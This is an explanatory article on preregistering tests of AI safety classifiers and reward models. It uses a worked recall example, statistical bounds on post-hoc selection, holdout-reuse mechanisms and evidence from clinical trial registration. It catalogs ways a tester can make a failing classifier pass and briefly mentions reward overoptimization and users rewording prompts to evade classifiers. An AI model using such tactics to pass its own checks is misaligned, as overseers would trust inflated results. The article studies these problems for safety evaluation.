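# Preregistering the validation of safety classifiers and reward models

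## What is validated, and what can be fixed in advance

Preregistration means writing down, before any results are in, what a study will measure and what will count as success. It was first required in clinical trials, psychologists adopted it later, and a few AI researchers now apply it to tests of language models. It could also be used to validate safety proxies. A safety proxy is a learned signal that a developer uses in place of a safety requirement nobody can measure directly at scale. That requirement, for instance that a chatbot gives no serious help with weapons, is called the target constraint. Before relying on the proxy, the developer tests whether it tracks the constraint, and the people who run that test often have reasons to want the proxy to pass.

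### Safety classifiers and reward models

A safety classifier is a model that scores how harmful a request, answer or action is. The developer sets a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it, usually to block it or pass it on for a closer check. Developers train the classifier on many examples labeled harmful or harmless, adjusting it until its scores agree with the labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such classifiers, which the AI company Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team trained them on synthetic examples using a "constitution", a written statement of what the classifier should block and allow. For one version, the team set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. The final system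 flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

The label is itself a proxy, because whether an answer gives serious help with a weapon depends on who asks and what that person can already do, and annotators can observe neither. Topic is also a poor guide. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another classifier built from a constitution, notes that categories such as cyber abuse and self-harm contain both harmful requests and legitimate ones, such as defensive analysis and victim support. Its developers wrote down both sides of the boundary before they generated any training data, so a classifier trained this way learns the boundary as one document defines it.

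Reward models score answers by how good they are, with safety as one ingredient. Developers use them mainly to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model toward whatever scored well. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers. The training data, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or an automatic judge preferred one to the other. Training fits the scores r to a formula that turns a difference in score into a probability:

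P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so no particular score means "safe enough", and a developer who wants a pass mark has to base it on something other than the formula.

A reward model captures which answers people preferred, which can differ from what they want, and heavy training against the model exposes the difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this effect in experiments, where optimizing against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower quality as measured by a stronger, "gold-standard" reward model. A tester can therefore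 validate a reward model in at least two ways, by its accuracy on a benchmark or by the quality of the model trained with it, and the two can disagree. Malik and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest score on their benchmark does not necessarily produce the best trained model, because results can fall sharply when the reward model and the model being trained come from different model families.

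### The running example

A classifier's recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither measures performance well alone, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for such classifiers, reports both for this reason. It also reports the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

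Suppose a developer will deploy a classifier in front of a chatbot only if it catches at least 95% of harmful prompts and flags at most 0.5% of harmless ones. That rule is the success criterion. The test uses 400 harmful and 20,000 harmless prompts, so the classifier may miss at most 20 harmful prompts and wrongly flag at most 100 harmless ones.

These prompts should be new to the classifier and to its makers. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, set out the standard arrangement in machine learning. Developers fit candidate models to a training set, compare the candidates on a separate validation set, and measure the winner on a test set that they use once. They can go back and forth between the first two sets as often as they like, at the risk of fitting the quirks of the validation set, and the single use of the test set is there to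 catch that. (The "validation set" is a tool for choosing among models. "Validating" a safety proxy means the final check, which belongs on the test set.)

Suppose the classifier catches 376 of the 400 harmful prompts (94%) in the first run and wrongly flags 80 harmless ones (0.4%). It fails by four prompts. These results are invented, but testers of real systems face the same choices that could turn this failure into a pass.

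### Choices open to the tester

The first is who labels the prompts. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a study of whether guardrails respect a user's authorization, three annotators with security experience agreed on 186 of 200 cases, and discussing the other 14 changed three of the majority labels. A similar rate in the running example would change six labels. If all six were for prompts that the classifier had missed, and the annotators changed them to harmless, recall would be 376 out of 394, or 95.4%. Agreement is often lower. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of risk awareness in AI agents, the three annotators were unanimous on 165 of the 243 items kept in the human check.

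*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons annotators disagree into three groups. Some annotators misread the task, for example by judging the whole conversation when the instructions say to judge only the answer. Some face an ambiguous policy, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether quoting it in a lesson counts. Others hold different views of what is harmful. The first problem calls for better training, the second for a clearer policy, and the third for deliberation about whose view should count. The usual majority vote doesn't show which remedy a case needs. A tester who wants a pass can therefore blame an inconvenient label on a careless annotator, and often nobody can show otherwise.

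Researchers can also drop disputed cases from the test. *AURA-Eval* started from 251 sampled items and dropped eight, seven of them from one of its three kinds of label. This is defensible, since a prompt on which experts cannot agree makes a poor test item, but it can also raise the score. In the running example, dropping only five misses lifts recall to 376 out of 395, or 95.2%. *Same Operation, Different Permission* more cautiously kept two cases that stayed unresolved under a stricter reading of the rules, and also reported the results without them.

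Then there is the matter of which harms count, and how to average over them. Let the 400 harmful prompts fall into three categories:

| Category | Prompts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber abuse | 240 | 220 | 91.7% |
| Weapons | 100 | 97 | 97.0% |
| Self-harm | 60 | 59 | 98.3% |
| All prompts pooled | 400 | 376 | 94.0% |

The plain average of the three category figures is 95.7%, which is a pass. The classifier fails if the tester pools the prompts or requires 95% in every category. If the tester leaves cyber abuse to another team's classifier, recall on the rest is 97.5%. These are all ordinary choices. Malik and colleagues score *RewardBench 2* by an unweighted average over six domains, although the smallest has 102 items and the largest 495. The choice is also easy to overlook. When Hofman and colleagues had six doctoral students write down their metrics before training a model,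 some forgot to specify whether they would report results for each class or an average over classes.

When a language model does the classifying, the wording of its instructions can change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for a single judge model, all with the same definition of harm, and applied them to six models' answers to 400 harmful prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Most of the spread came from surface rewording, such as using "senior AI safety evaluator" instead of "seasoned content safety specialist". For GPT-4.1's answers, the range was only 2.1 percentage points. The effect of wording also varied by topic, from 39.6 points for copyright to none for harassment, so the choice of categories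 and the choice of wording affect each other. Without human labels for comparison, Zhang could not tell which wording was most accurate, so a tester could defend any of the 12.

Changing the threshold is the most direct way to change the result. The first run left room for 20 more false alarms, and a slightly lower threshold might catch 381 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 97 harmless ones, which would meet both criteria. Common practice is to use 0.5, but that doesn't settle the choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety models in Southeast Asian languages, found that the F1 scores of two widely used classifiers peaked at thresholds near 0.1. A tester can also derive the threshold from a rule, but rules differ too. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two for its classifiers, which it evaluates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. One finds the best balance between catching harmful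 texts and leaving harmless ones alone. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text, so the classifier misses none of them. Because this 100% recall follows from how the threshold was set, it is not evidence that the classifier will catch new harmful texts.

The last decision is when to stop collecting data. A tester who sees the classifier catch 94% of 400 harmful prompts may collect another 100, find that it catches 99 of them, and stop at 475 out of 500, exactly 95%. If it had caught 93, the tester might have kept collecting. In psychology, the cost of recruiting people limits this somewhat. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that another run with an AI system takes seconds and costs pennies, and that the discarded runs usually leave no trace in the published paper.

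Analytic flexibility is the set of defensible choices left open to whoever analyses the data. Seven choices with two options each make 128 possible analyses of one classifier. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that such flexibility greatly raises the rate of false positives in psychology. By the same reasoning, it raises the chance of passing a classifier that should fail.

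### What a preregistration contains

For a safety proxy, a preregistration is a dated record of the questions, data, metrics, thresholds and success criteria, made before anyone has seen the results. In the running example, it would name the annotators and the rule for settling their disagreements, list the harm categories, give the threshold as a number, specify pooled recall as the metric, and fix the test at 400 and 20,000 prompts. Vaccaro would add the exact model version and the full text of every prompt, since a paraphrase would leave the wording undecided. Researchers using the template also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since a properly filed plan doesn't rule out that they tested 15 wordings and registered the one with the best result.

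A registered report also involves outside reviewers. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) describes two stages of review. Reviewers assess the question, methods and analysis plan before the study begins. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the finished article whatever the result. The researchers then carry out the study and submit the article for a second review.

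An analysis is confirmatory if the researchers fixed it before seeing the results, and exploratory if they chose or changed it afterwards. Exploratory work is legitimate and often produces new ideas, but a surprising pattern found that way needs a fresh test. Rubin (2025) objects that neither statistical theory nor the philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the distinction. For a deployment decision, a definition based on timing is mostly good enough, provided that somebody can check when the analyses were fixed.

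Willroth and Atherton (2024) define a deviation as any discrepancy between what researchers planned in the preregistration and what they did in the final article, whether or not they disclose it. They distinguish deviations from "unregistered steps", which are decisions the plan should have covered but did not. Unregistered steps are hard to avoid. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, van Drimmelen, Slagboom and colleagues (2024) observed two medical research groups for a year and saw one team discover that its protocol required a questionnaire "before the intervention" without saying how long before. A classifier plan that promises "expert labels" without further detail is similarly incomplete.

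### Three motives for changing a plan

Some changes to a registered plan correct an error in it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered a study of how the software around a language model affects its safety scores, then realised that one set of test items, meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not test a safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the registration and kept the old items as a control. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues more generally that a deviation can weaken a test or make it more severe, meaning more likely to expose a false claim, and that it can make the conclusions more valid.

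Other changes come from self-deception. The tester sees a result of 94%, rechecks the 24 misses, and finds that several have doubtful labels. The tester does not recheck the 376 successes, some of which may have equally doubtful labels. Simmons and colleagues, whom van Drimmelen and colleagues quote, described people as "remarkably adept at reaching justifiable conclusions that mesh with their desires". The tester need not be acting in bad faith, and each new label may be correct, but rechecking only the misses biases the result.

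The third motive is deliberate selection, where the tester knows the classifier failed and searches for an analysis that passes it. Self-deception and deliberate selection together make up motivated tuning, which means making the open choices, knowingly or not, in favor of the result one wants.

An outsider cannot tell from a change why the tester made it. Dropping five disputed prompts looks the same in all three cases, and the tester may be unsure which one applies. A dated record can show when the change was made. Willroth and Atherton ask authors to report whether each deviation came before data collection, before the results were known or after, because a change that depends on the data carries more risk of bias. A tester who fears self-deception can use the record to "tie my hands in advance", as the psychologist Brian Nosek puts it, without anyone else's help. But unless someone else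 controls the test data, a tester intent on deliberate selection can run the test in private, write the plan afterwards and register it as new.

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, so most of the evidence on whether it works has to come from other fields. The question is whether fixing choices in advance prevents self-deception and deliberate selection, and whether it can do so without blocking the correction of genuine errors.

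## Statistical theory: how choosing after seeing results inflates them

A classifier that should fail validation can pass by luck, and a tester who can choose among analyses after seeing the results has more chances of a lucky pass. We can use probability theory to calculate the size of this effect, and therefore how much error preregistration can remove. Preregistration has much less effect on errors that don't depend on the tester's choices.

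### One analysis and twenty

Suppose the classifier in the running example has a true recall of 93%. Given an endless supply of harmful prompts like those in the test, it would catch 93% of them, so it falls short of the required 95%. In a sample of 400 it misses 28 on average, but some samples are easier than others, and the test allows 20 misses. The chance of a pass is the binomial probability of 20 misses or fewer:

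P(pass) = sum over m = 0, …, 20 of C(400, m) × 0.07^m × 0.93^(400 − m) ≈ 0.066

Here C(400, m) is the number of ways to pick m prompts out of 400. One fixed analysis therefore passes this classifier about once in 15 tests. (This calculation and those that follow leave the false-positive criterion aside.)

If the tester runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance that at least one shows 95% or more is 1 − (1 − 0.066)^20, or about 74%. The chance is 29% with five analyses and 97% with fifty.

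"Independent" means that chance affects each analysis separately, as if the tester drew 400 new prompts each time and threw away the failures. Testers can do this with AI systems, where another run is cheap. But most of a tester's choices, such as whose labels to use or which disputed cases to drop, reuse the same 400 prompts. A harmful prompt that the classifier plainly missed counts against it in nearly every version, so the results are correlated, and each extra analysis raises the chance of a pass by less than an independent one would. By a normal approximation, 20 analyses with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair would produce at least one pass about 40% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure is about 17%, still well above the 6.6% for a single analysis.

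Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of overlap among 66 image classifiers. On average, any two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The researchers argue that this similarity helps explain why some public benchmarks have remained reliable through years of reuse.

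Some choices raise the score without any luck. If the tester leaves out cyber abuse, where the classifier is weakest, recall on the remaining categories may really be higher, and a second test would confirm it. The reported number is then accurate, but for an easier question than the one the developer asked. The best-of-k calculation doesn't cover this case.

### How far the best result exceeds the truth

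Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a bound on the average exaggeration. If an analyst has k estimates, each with random error of standard deviation σ, and reports the largest, the report exceeds the truth on average by at most

σ × √(2 ln k)

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the bound becomes close to exact as k grows. In the running example, σ is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400), or 1.28 percentage points, so the bound for 20 analyses is 3.1 points. The largest of 20 such errors is actually 2.4 points on average. A tester who always reports the best of 20 analyses will therefore report a recall of about 95.4%, on average, for a classifier whose true recall is 93%.

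Going from 20 analyses to 400 raises the bound only from 3.1 to 4.4 points, because the logarithm grows slowly. Using four times as many prompts would halve the bound. With 40,000 harmful prompts, the bound for 20 analyses is 0.3 points, so a tester gains very little by choosing the most favorable one. But harmful prompts with trustworthy labels are expensive, and few testers will have that many.

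Russo and Zou's general result replaces ln k with a quantity they call information usage, written I:

average exaggeration ≤ σ × √(2I)

I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates, which measures how strongly the choice of what to report depends on noise in the data. When the analyst reports the best result from k independent and equally good analyses, I equals ln k. If the analyst made the choice beforehand, or explored only on separate data, both I and the bias are zero. Some ways of looking at the data can cause more bias than others. A tester who computes recall 20 ways before choosing an analysis learns which one makes the classifier look best, while a tester who only checks the prompts for duplicates learns little about this.

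### How many cases a claim needs

A measured recall of 95% is weak evidence that true recall is at least 95%. A classifier whose true recall is exactly 95% would pass the running example's test 56% of the time, and one with slightly lower recall would pass almost as often. To claim with 95% confidence that true recall is at least 95%, a developer needs a result that a classifier with true recall of 95% or lower would produce at most 5% of the time.

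The simplest such result is a run with no misses. A classifier with a recall of 95% catches 59 harmful prompts in a row with probability 0.95^59, which is 4.8%, while for 58 prompts the probability is still just over 5%. So 59 harmful cases with no miss support "recall of at least 95%" at 95% confidence. Manufacturers use the same rule for product samples, and the trade publication Quality Digest gives it as

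n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence and R the required success rate. For the other half of the running example, a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, the formula asks for 598 harmless prompts with no false alarm.

Each miss raises the number of harmful prompts the tester needs, to 93 with one miss. With 400 prompts, the tester can make the claim only if the classifier misses at most 12, not the 20 that the running example allows. Under this stricter criterion, the classifier with a recall of 93% passes about once in 2,500 tests, and even the best of 20 independent analyses would pass less than 1% of the time. But a good classifier would often fail too. One with a true recall of 97% would miss more than 12 prompts about 42% of the time. Using more prompts would reduce that risk.

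These figures hold only if the tester fixed the sample size beforehand. Suppose the tester plans for 59 prompts, sees one miss, then adds 34 more prompts and sees no others. One miss in 93 seems to satisfy the rule. But a classifier with a true recall of exactly 95% would pass 7.5% of the time, either with no misses in the first 59 prompts or with one miss in all 93, so the real confidence is below the 95% that the tester reports.

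### Choosing the threshold on the test data

A classifier's threshold is usually a number on a continuous scale, so a tester can easily try thousands of values. Neighboring thresholds give nearly identical results because only a few prompts have scores between them. Picking the best threshold after seeing the results therefore inflates them less than picking the best of thousands of independent analyses would, but the inflation can still decide whether the classifier passes.

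If a tester sets the threshold at the 380th highest score among the 400 harmful prompts, measured recall is 95% for any classifier, so it is no longer a test of the classifier. If the scores have no ties, true recall at that threshold is below 95% in 56% of cases. The average shortfall on new prompts is only about 0.2 percentage points.

Inflation grows when harmful cases are few and the tester searches for the cutoff that gives the best results. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled data from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, and treated the pool as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies from it at each of several sample sizes. In each simulated study, they picked the cutoff that maximized the sum of sensitivity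 (the medical name for recall) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears). They compared the results with the population's values at its own best cutoff, a score of 8.

| Participants per study | Sensitivity overstated, cutoff chosen on the data | Sensitivity overstated, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
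| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The chosen cutoffs also varied widely, from 2 to 21 in studies of 100 people. Estimated specificity stayed within one point of the true value throughout, largely because a study of 100 included about 90 people without depression, who were used to estimate specificity, and only about 10 with it, who were used to estimate sensitivity. Validations of safety classifiers have a similar imbalance, since harmless prompts are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

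A tester can use data to choose a threshold and still get a valid guarantee if the rule for choosing is set beforehand. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies one such method, *fixed sequence testing*, to machine-learning models. Before seeing the data, the tester lists candidate thresholds in order, starting with the one most likely to be safe. For recall, that is the lowest threshold, which flags the most prompts. The tester then works up the list, testing whether the data support a recall of at least 95%, and stops at the first threshold that fails. With 400 prompts, a threshold passes if it has at most 12 misses. The tester can use any threshold that passed before the stop, and the chance of accepting any threshold whose true recall is below 95% is at most 5%. If the candidates have no natural order, the tester can instead divide the 5% chance of error equally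 among them. With 20 candidates, a threshold then passes only if it has at most 8 misses.

A preregistration can therefore specify a rule instead of a number. The guarantee in *ShiftGuard* (2026), a method for deciding when to accept an image classifier's answer, works the same way. It covers every combination of method, threshold and calibration size on a list. It remains valid even though the final combination is chosen after comparing them all, because the list was complete before anyone looked at the calibration labels.

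Such rules need enough data. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets thresholds for classifiers that block actions by AI agents, using examples of legitimate actions to hold the false-positive rate to a target. With a target of 1%, calibration on 100 examples met the target on average, but individual calibration samples could give a rate above it, which is unsurprising when 1% of the sample is one example. Its developers recommend at least 1,000. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes a more general safeguard for detectors of unsafe content. It bounds the error at all thresholds simultaneously by √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), where n is the number of examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For the running example's 20,000 harmless prompts and a δ of 5%, the bound is just under one percentage point, which is too wide to be useful for a false-positive limit of 0.5%.

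### When each choice depends on the last result

The analyses discussed so far could all have been listed before the test. Developers, however, often look at a result, change the classifier, test it again on the same data, and use the new result to choose the next change. After a few rounds the classifier itself depends on the quirks of the test set, which is called adaptive overfitting. Software can now do this unaided. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that use benchmark examples to search for better prompts, so the examples used to measure the final system have also helped to choose it.

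Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be using data that contained no pattern. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. They split the points evenly into a training set and a holdout (test) set. An imaginary analyst computed each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set, then checked those correlations on the holdout set. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlations had the same sign and were large enough in both sets, and built a classifier in which the 500 strongest voted on the label.

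This classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but about 50% on fresh data. The analyst had used the holdout set to confirm what the training set suggested, and each attribute that survived this check had agreed with the holdout labels by luck. Each attribute's lucky advantage was slight, but a vote of 500 of them produced a large advantage on those labels. A developer who keeps only the features of a safety classifier that "also work on the test set" makes the same mistake.

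Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst has the training set in full and may ask about any quantity that can be averaged over examples, such as a classifier's accuracy. Whoever runs the algorithm chooses a tolerance T, an amount of random noise and a budget B. It then works as follows:

1. Add a little noise to T, so that the analyst cannot know exactly where the line falls.
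2. For each question, compute the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than the noisy tolerance (with more noise added for each question), return the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout average is close to it.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with noise added, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for the tolerance.
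5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise keeps any single example in the holdout set from having much influence on an answer. Computer scientists developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect people whose records are in a database. It works here because an analyst who cannot learn about individual examples cannot tailor a classifier to them. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout with a tolerance of 0.04 prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

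The guarantee covers any analyst, including one who is trying to overfit. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value for as long as fewer than B of the questions concern quantities that the training set misstates by more than τ/2. The holdout set must have a size of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

where m is the number of questions. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that expose overfitting can grow only with about its square.

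The constants in this formula are very large. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 2 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proof requires about 28 million holdout examples. If the tester had fixed the 20 analyses in advance, the standard Hoeffding inequality would give the same accuracy with about 8,400. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the proof covers the worst possible analyst, and Thresholdout worked in the experiment with 10,000 examples and looser settings. Still, the theorem gives no usable guarantee at the sample sizes common in safety testing, where Hoeffding's inequality does give one for analyses fixed in advance.

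Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler mechanism for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The mechanism publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. On an ordinary leaderboard, a participant can submit random guesses, keep those that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With k submissions and n test examples, the resulting inflation is on the order of √(k/n). Because the Ladder doesn't reveal small lucky gains, its error grows only with the cube root of ln(kn)/n.

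This protection depends on having a single score to improve. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that it weakens as the number of criteria rises, because a submission that is not the best overall can still be the best under some weighting of the criteria, and each such record reveals something about the test set. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick. When the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, the attacker ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard published per-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. But safety classifiers are normally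 scored on recall for each category of harm and on false-positive rate, so they resemble the more vulnerable case.

A stricter custodian could answer only "pass" or "fail". *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that modify themselves. Even these answers reveal some information about the test data. Another result from Dwork and colleagues shows that after b such answers, the chance that the next submission passes wrongly can be up to 2^b times the chance for a submission fixed in advance. Under the stricter criterion of 12 misses, the classifier with a recall of 93% has a 0.04% chance of passing. For a new classifier no better than that one, the upper limit on this chance is 0.3% after three answers and about 41% after ten.

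All of these mechanisms reduce I, the dependence of the choice on the noise, by limiting what the test set reveals, whereas preregistration does so by limiting what the analyst may choose. Thresholdout and the Ladder leave developers free to explore and change their minds, but somebody has to keep the test data away from them and run the mechanism honestly. Preregistration needs only a dated document and works with test sets of ordinary size, but it permits very few changes after the first look, and a tester who holds the data can break it in secret. The two approaches also work well together, since a custodian can hold the data and run the registered analysis once.

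### Four sources of error

Selection is only one reason why a reported score can differ from how well a proxy tracks its target constraint. The total gap splits into four parts:

reported score − performance on the target constraint = selection error + sampling error + label error + distribution shift

Suppose the tester in the running example drops five disputed misses and reports a recall of 95.2%. The table shows the steps from that number down to the classifier's recall in real use, where "harmful" is defined by the target constraint. The figures below 94.0% are invented.

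| Source of error | What changes | Recall | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection error | From the chosen analysis to the one that a plan would have fixed | 95.2% → 94.0% | 1.2 points |
| Sampling error | From these 400 prompts to an endless supply of similar ones | 94.0% → 93.0% | 1.0 point |
| Label error | From the annotators' labels to correct ones | 93.0% → 91.0% | 2.0 points |
| Distribution shift | From prompts like those in the test to prompts in real use | 91.0% → 86.0% | 5.0 points |

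Preregistration removes the selection error if the tester writes a complete plan before getting the results and then follows it. In this example, it shrinks the gap from 9.2 points to 8.0. Any part of the gap can also be negative, so errors sometimes cancel.

Preregistration can expose sampling error, though it does not remove it. Standard confidence intervals assume that the data did not influence the choice of analysis, and a registered analysis satisfies that assumption. For 376 catches out of 400, the lower 95% confidence limit on recall is 91.7%, so the true figure could be well under the requirement. The same interval around a result picked from 20 would be too optimistic. A plan can also set a sample size large enough to support the claim, or use the lower limit as the success criterion.

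Preregistration can't correct label error, because a registered analysis repeats any mistakes in the labels, and adding more prompts with the same kind of labels doesn't help. The choice of standard can also change the result, as it did for the depression questionnaire. An earlier analysis cited by Levis and colleagues found that the best cutoff was 10 when diagnoses came from clinicians' semistructured interviews, and 8 when they came from fully scripted interviews that laypeople can conduct. Mistaken labels can lower a classifier's score as well as raise it, but it is more worrying if the annotators and the classifier miss the same kind of harm, which is plausible when both follow the same written policy. If 20 of the supposedly harmless prompts were really harmful and the classifier missed all of them, recall would be 376 out of 420, or 89.5%, but the registered results would not show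 this.

Distribution shift is the difference between the test prompts and those the deployed system will meet. As Hofman and colleagues point out, the usual division into training, validation and test sets estimates performance on new examples from the same distribution. Every guarantee described above also applies to that distribution, and *ShiftGuard* states that its own does not extend to arbitrary shift. Even a change in the mix of topics can matter. If cyber abuse, the running example's weakest category, made up 90% of harmful requests after deployment instead of the test's 60%, and the other two categories shared the rest equally, overall recall would fall from 94.0% to 92.3%. People trying to get past a classifier will also change their wording once they learn what it blocks, and no sample taken before deployment contains those prompts.

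A preregistered plan may include a second round of labeling or a test on recent traffic, and both would reduce these errors. But registration itself does not correct poor labels or outdated prompts, so a tester who did the same work without registering it would get the same benefit.

### The easy pass mark

Preregistration fixes the success criterion but allows it to be lenient. If the developer registers a required recall of 90% instead of 95%, the classifier with a true recall of 93% passes a single analysis, run as registered, about 99% of the time. This is higher than its 74% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent analyses when the required recall is 95%.

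The choice of metric can also make a test too easy to pass, and this is harder to notice than a low pass mark. Harmless prompts make up 98% of the running example's test, so a classifier that never flags anything is right 98% of the time and would pass a registered criterion of "at least 97% accuracy". Hofman and colleagues give a real example from social media research. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be nearly 100% accurate, because very few posts are. On the same data, a model that predicts how many times each post will be shared explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could preregister either question, and one who had tried both in a private pilot would know which would give the more impressive result.

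Registration provides a dated pass criterion, which readers can compare with the harm the classifier is supposed to prevent. If the developer alone sets that criterion and no outsider makes the comparison before deployment, a weak classifier can pass without any tuning after the results are seen.

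## Clinical trials and diagnostic tests: what registration changed

Clinical researchers have had to register their trials for about two decades, and outsiders have often checked whether they kept to their plans. Like people who test classifiers, they may be tempted to report whichever results look best, because a trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital, each at several dates.

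### How trial registration works

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial, ideally before they recruit any patients. The most important part of the entry is the primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. By convention, the treatment succeeds if it beats the comparison on that measurement by a statistically significant margin. Secondary outcomes are other measurements that the researchers promise to report but don't use to decide whether the treatment worked. A complete definition of an outcome includes when it will be measured, since a drug may reduce deaths within one year but not within two.

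The registry dates each entry and keeps the old versions. Researchers can amend a plan, but anyone can look up what it was on the day the trial began.

A US law of 1997 created the largest trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, made it a condition of publication that a trial be registered before its first patient enrolled. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) calls the editors' action the key driver of registration. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code of ethics for medical research, contains a similar rule. Researchers in the United States and the European Union must also by law register many trials, including the outcomes they will measure, and since 2007 US law has required many of these researchers to post results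 in the registry.

Compliance with registration has been patchy. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of 31 studies, found that researchers had registered 3,267 of 6,788 published trials (48%). In the 19 studies that checked timing, only 676 of 4,272 trials (16%) were registered in advance, though the share ranged from 4% to 90% across studies.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

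The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from heart disease trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected the 55 large trials (direct costs above $500,000 a year) of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012. They recomputed each result in the same way. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

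Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome after seeing the results, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported success, depending on whether the two successful trials were among the 12. That is close to the 57% for the earlier trials.

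Several rival explanations fit the data poorly. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective old ones, which are harder to beat than a placebo, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry funding usually makes favorable results more likely, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Unpublished failures could have inflated the earlier success rate, but the NHLBI found that researchers had published 97% of its trials of this size. Drug companies were also finding fewer effective new drugs, but nearly all the later trials tested treatments that earlier studies had examined.

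Other explanations are possible. Ordinary heart care kept improving, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes further. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals also tightened their reporting standards at about the same time.

The choice of primary outcome also changed. By a count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a stand-in for illness, such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Improving a stand-in is usually easier than preventing deaths. But this change cannot fully explain the decline in successful trials, because success also became rarer among trials that measured deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events, falling from seven of 14 to one of 21.

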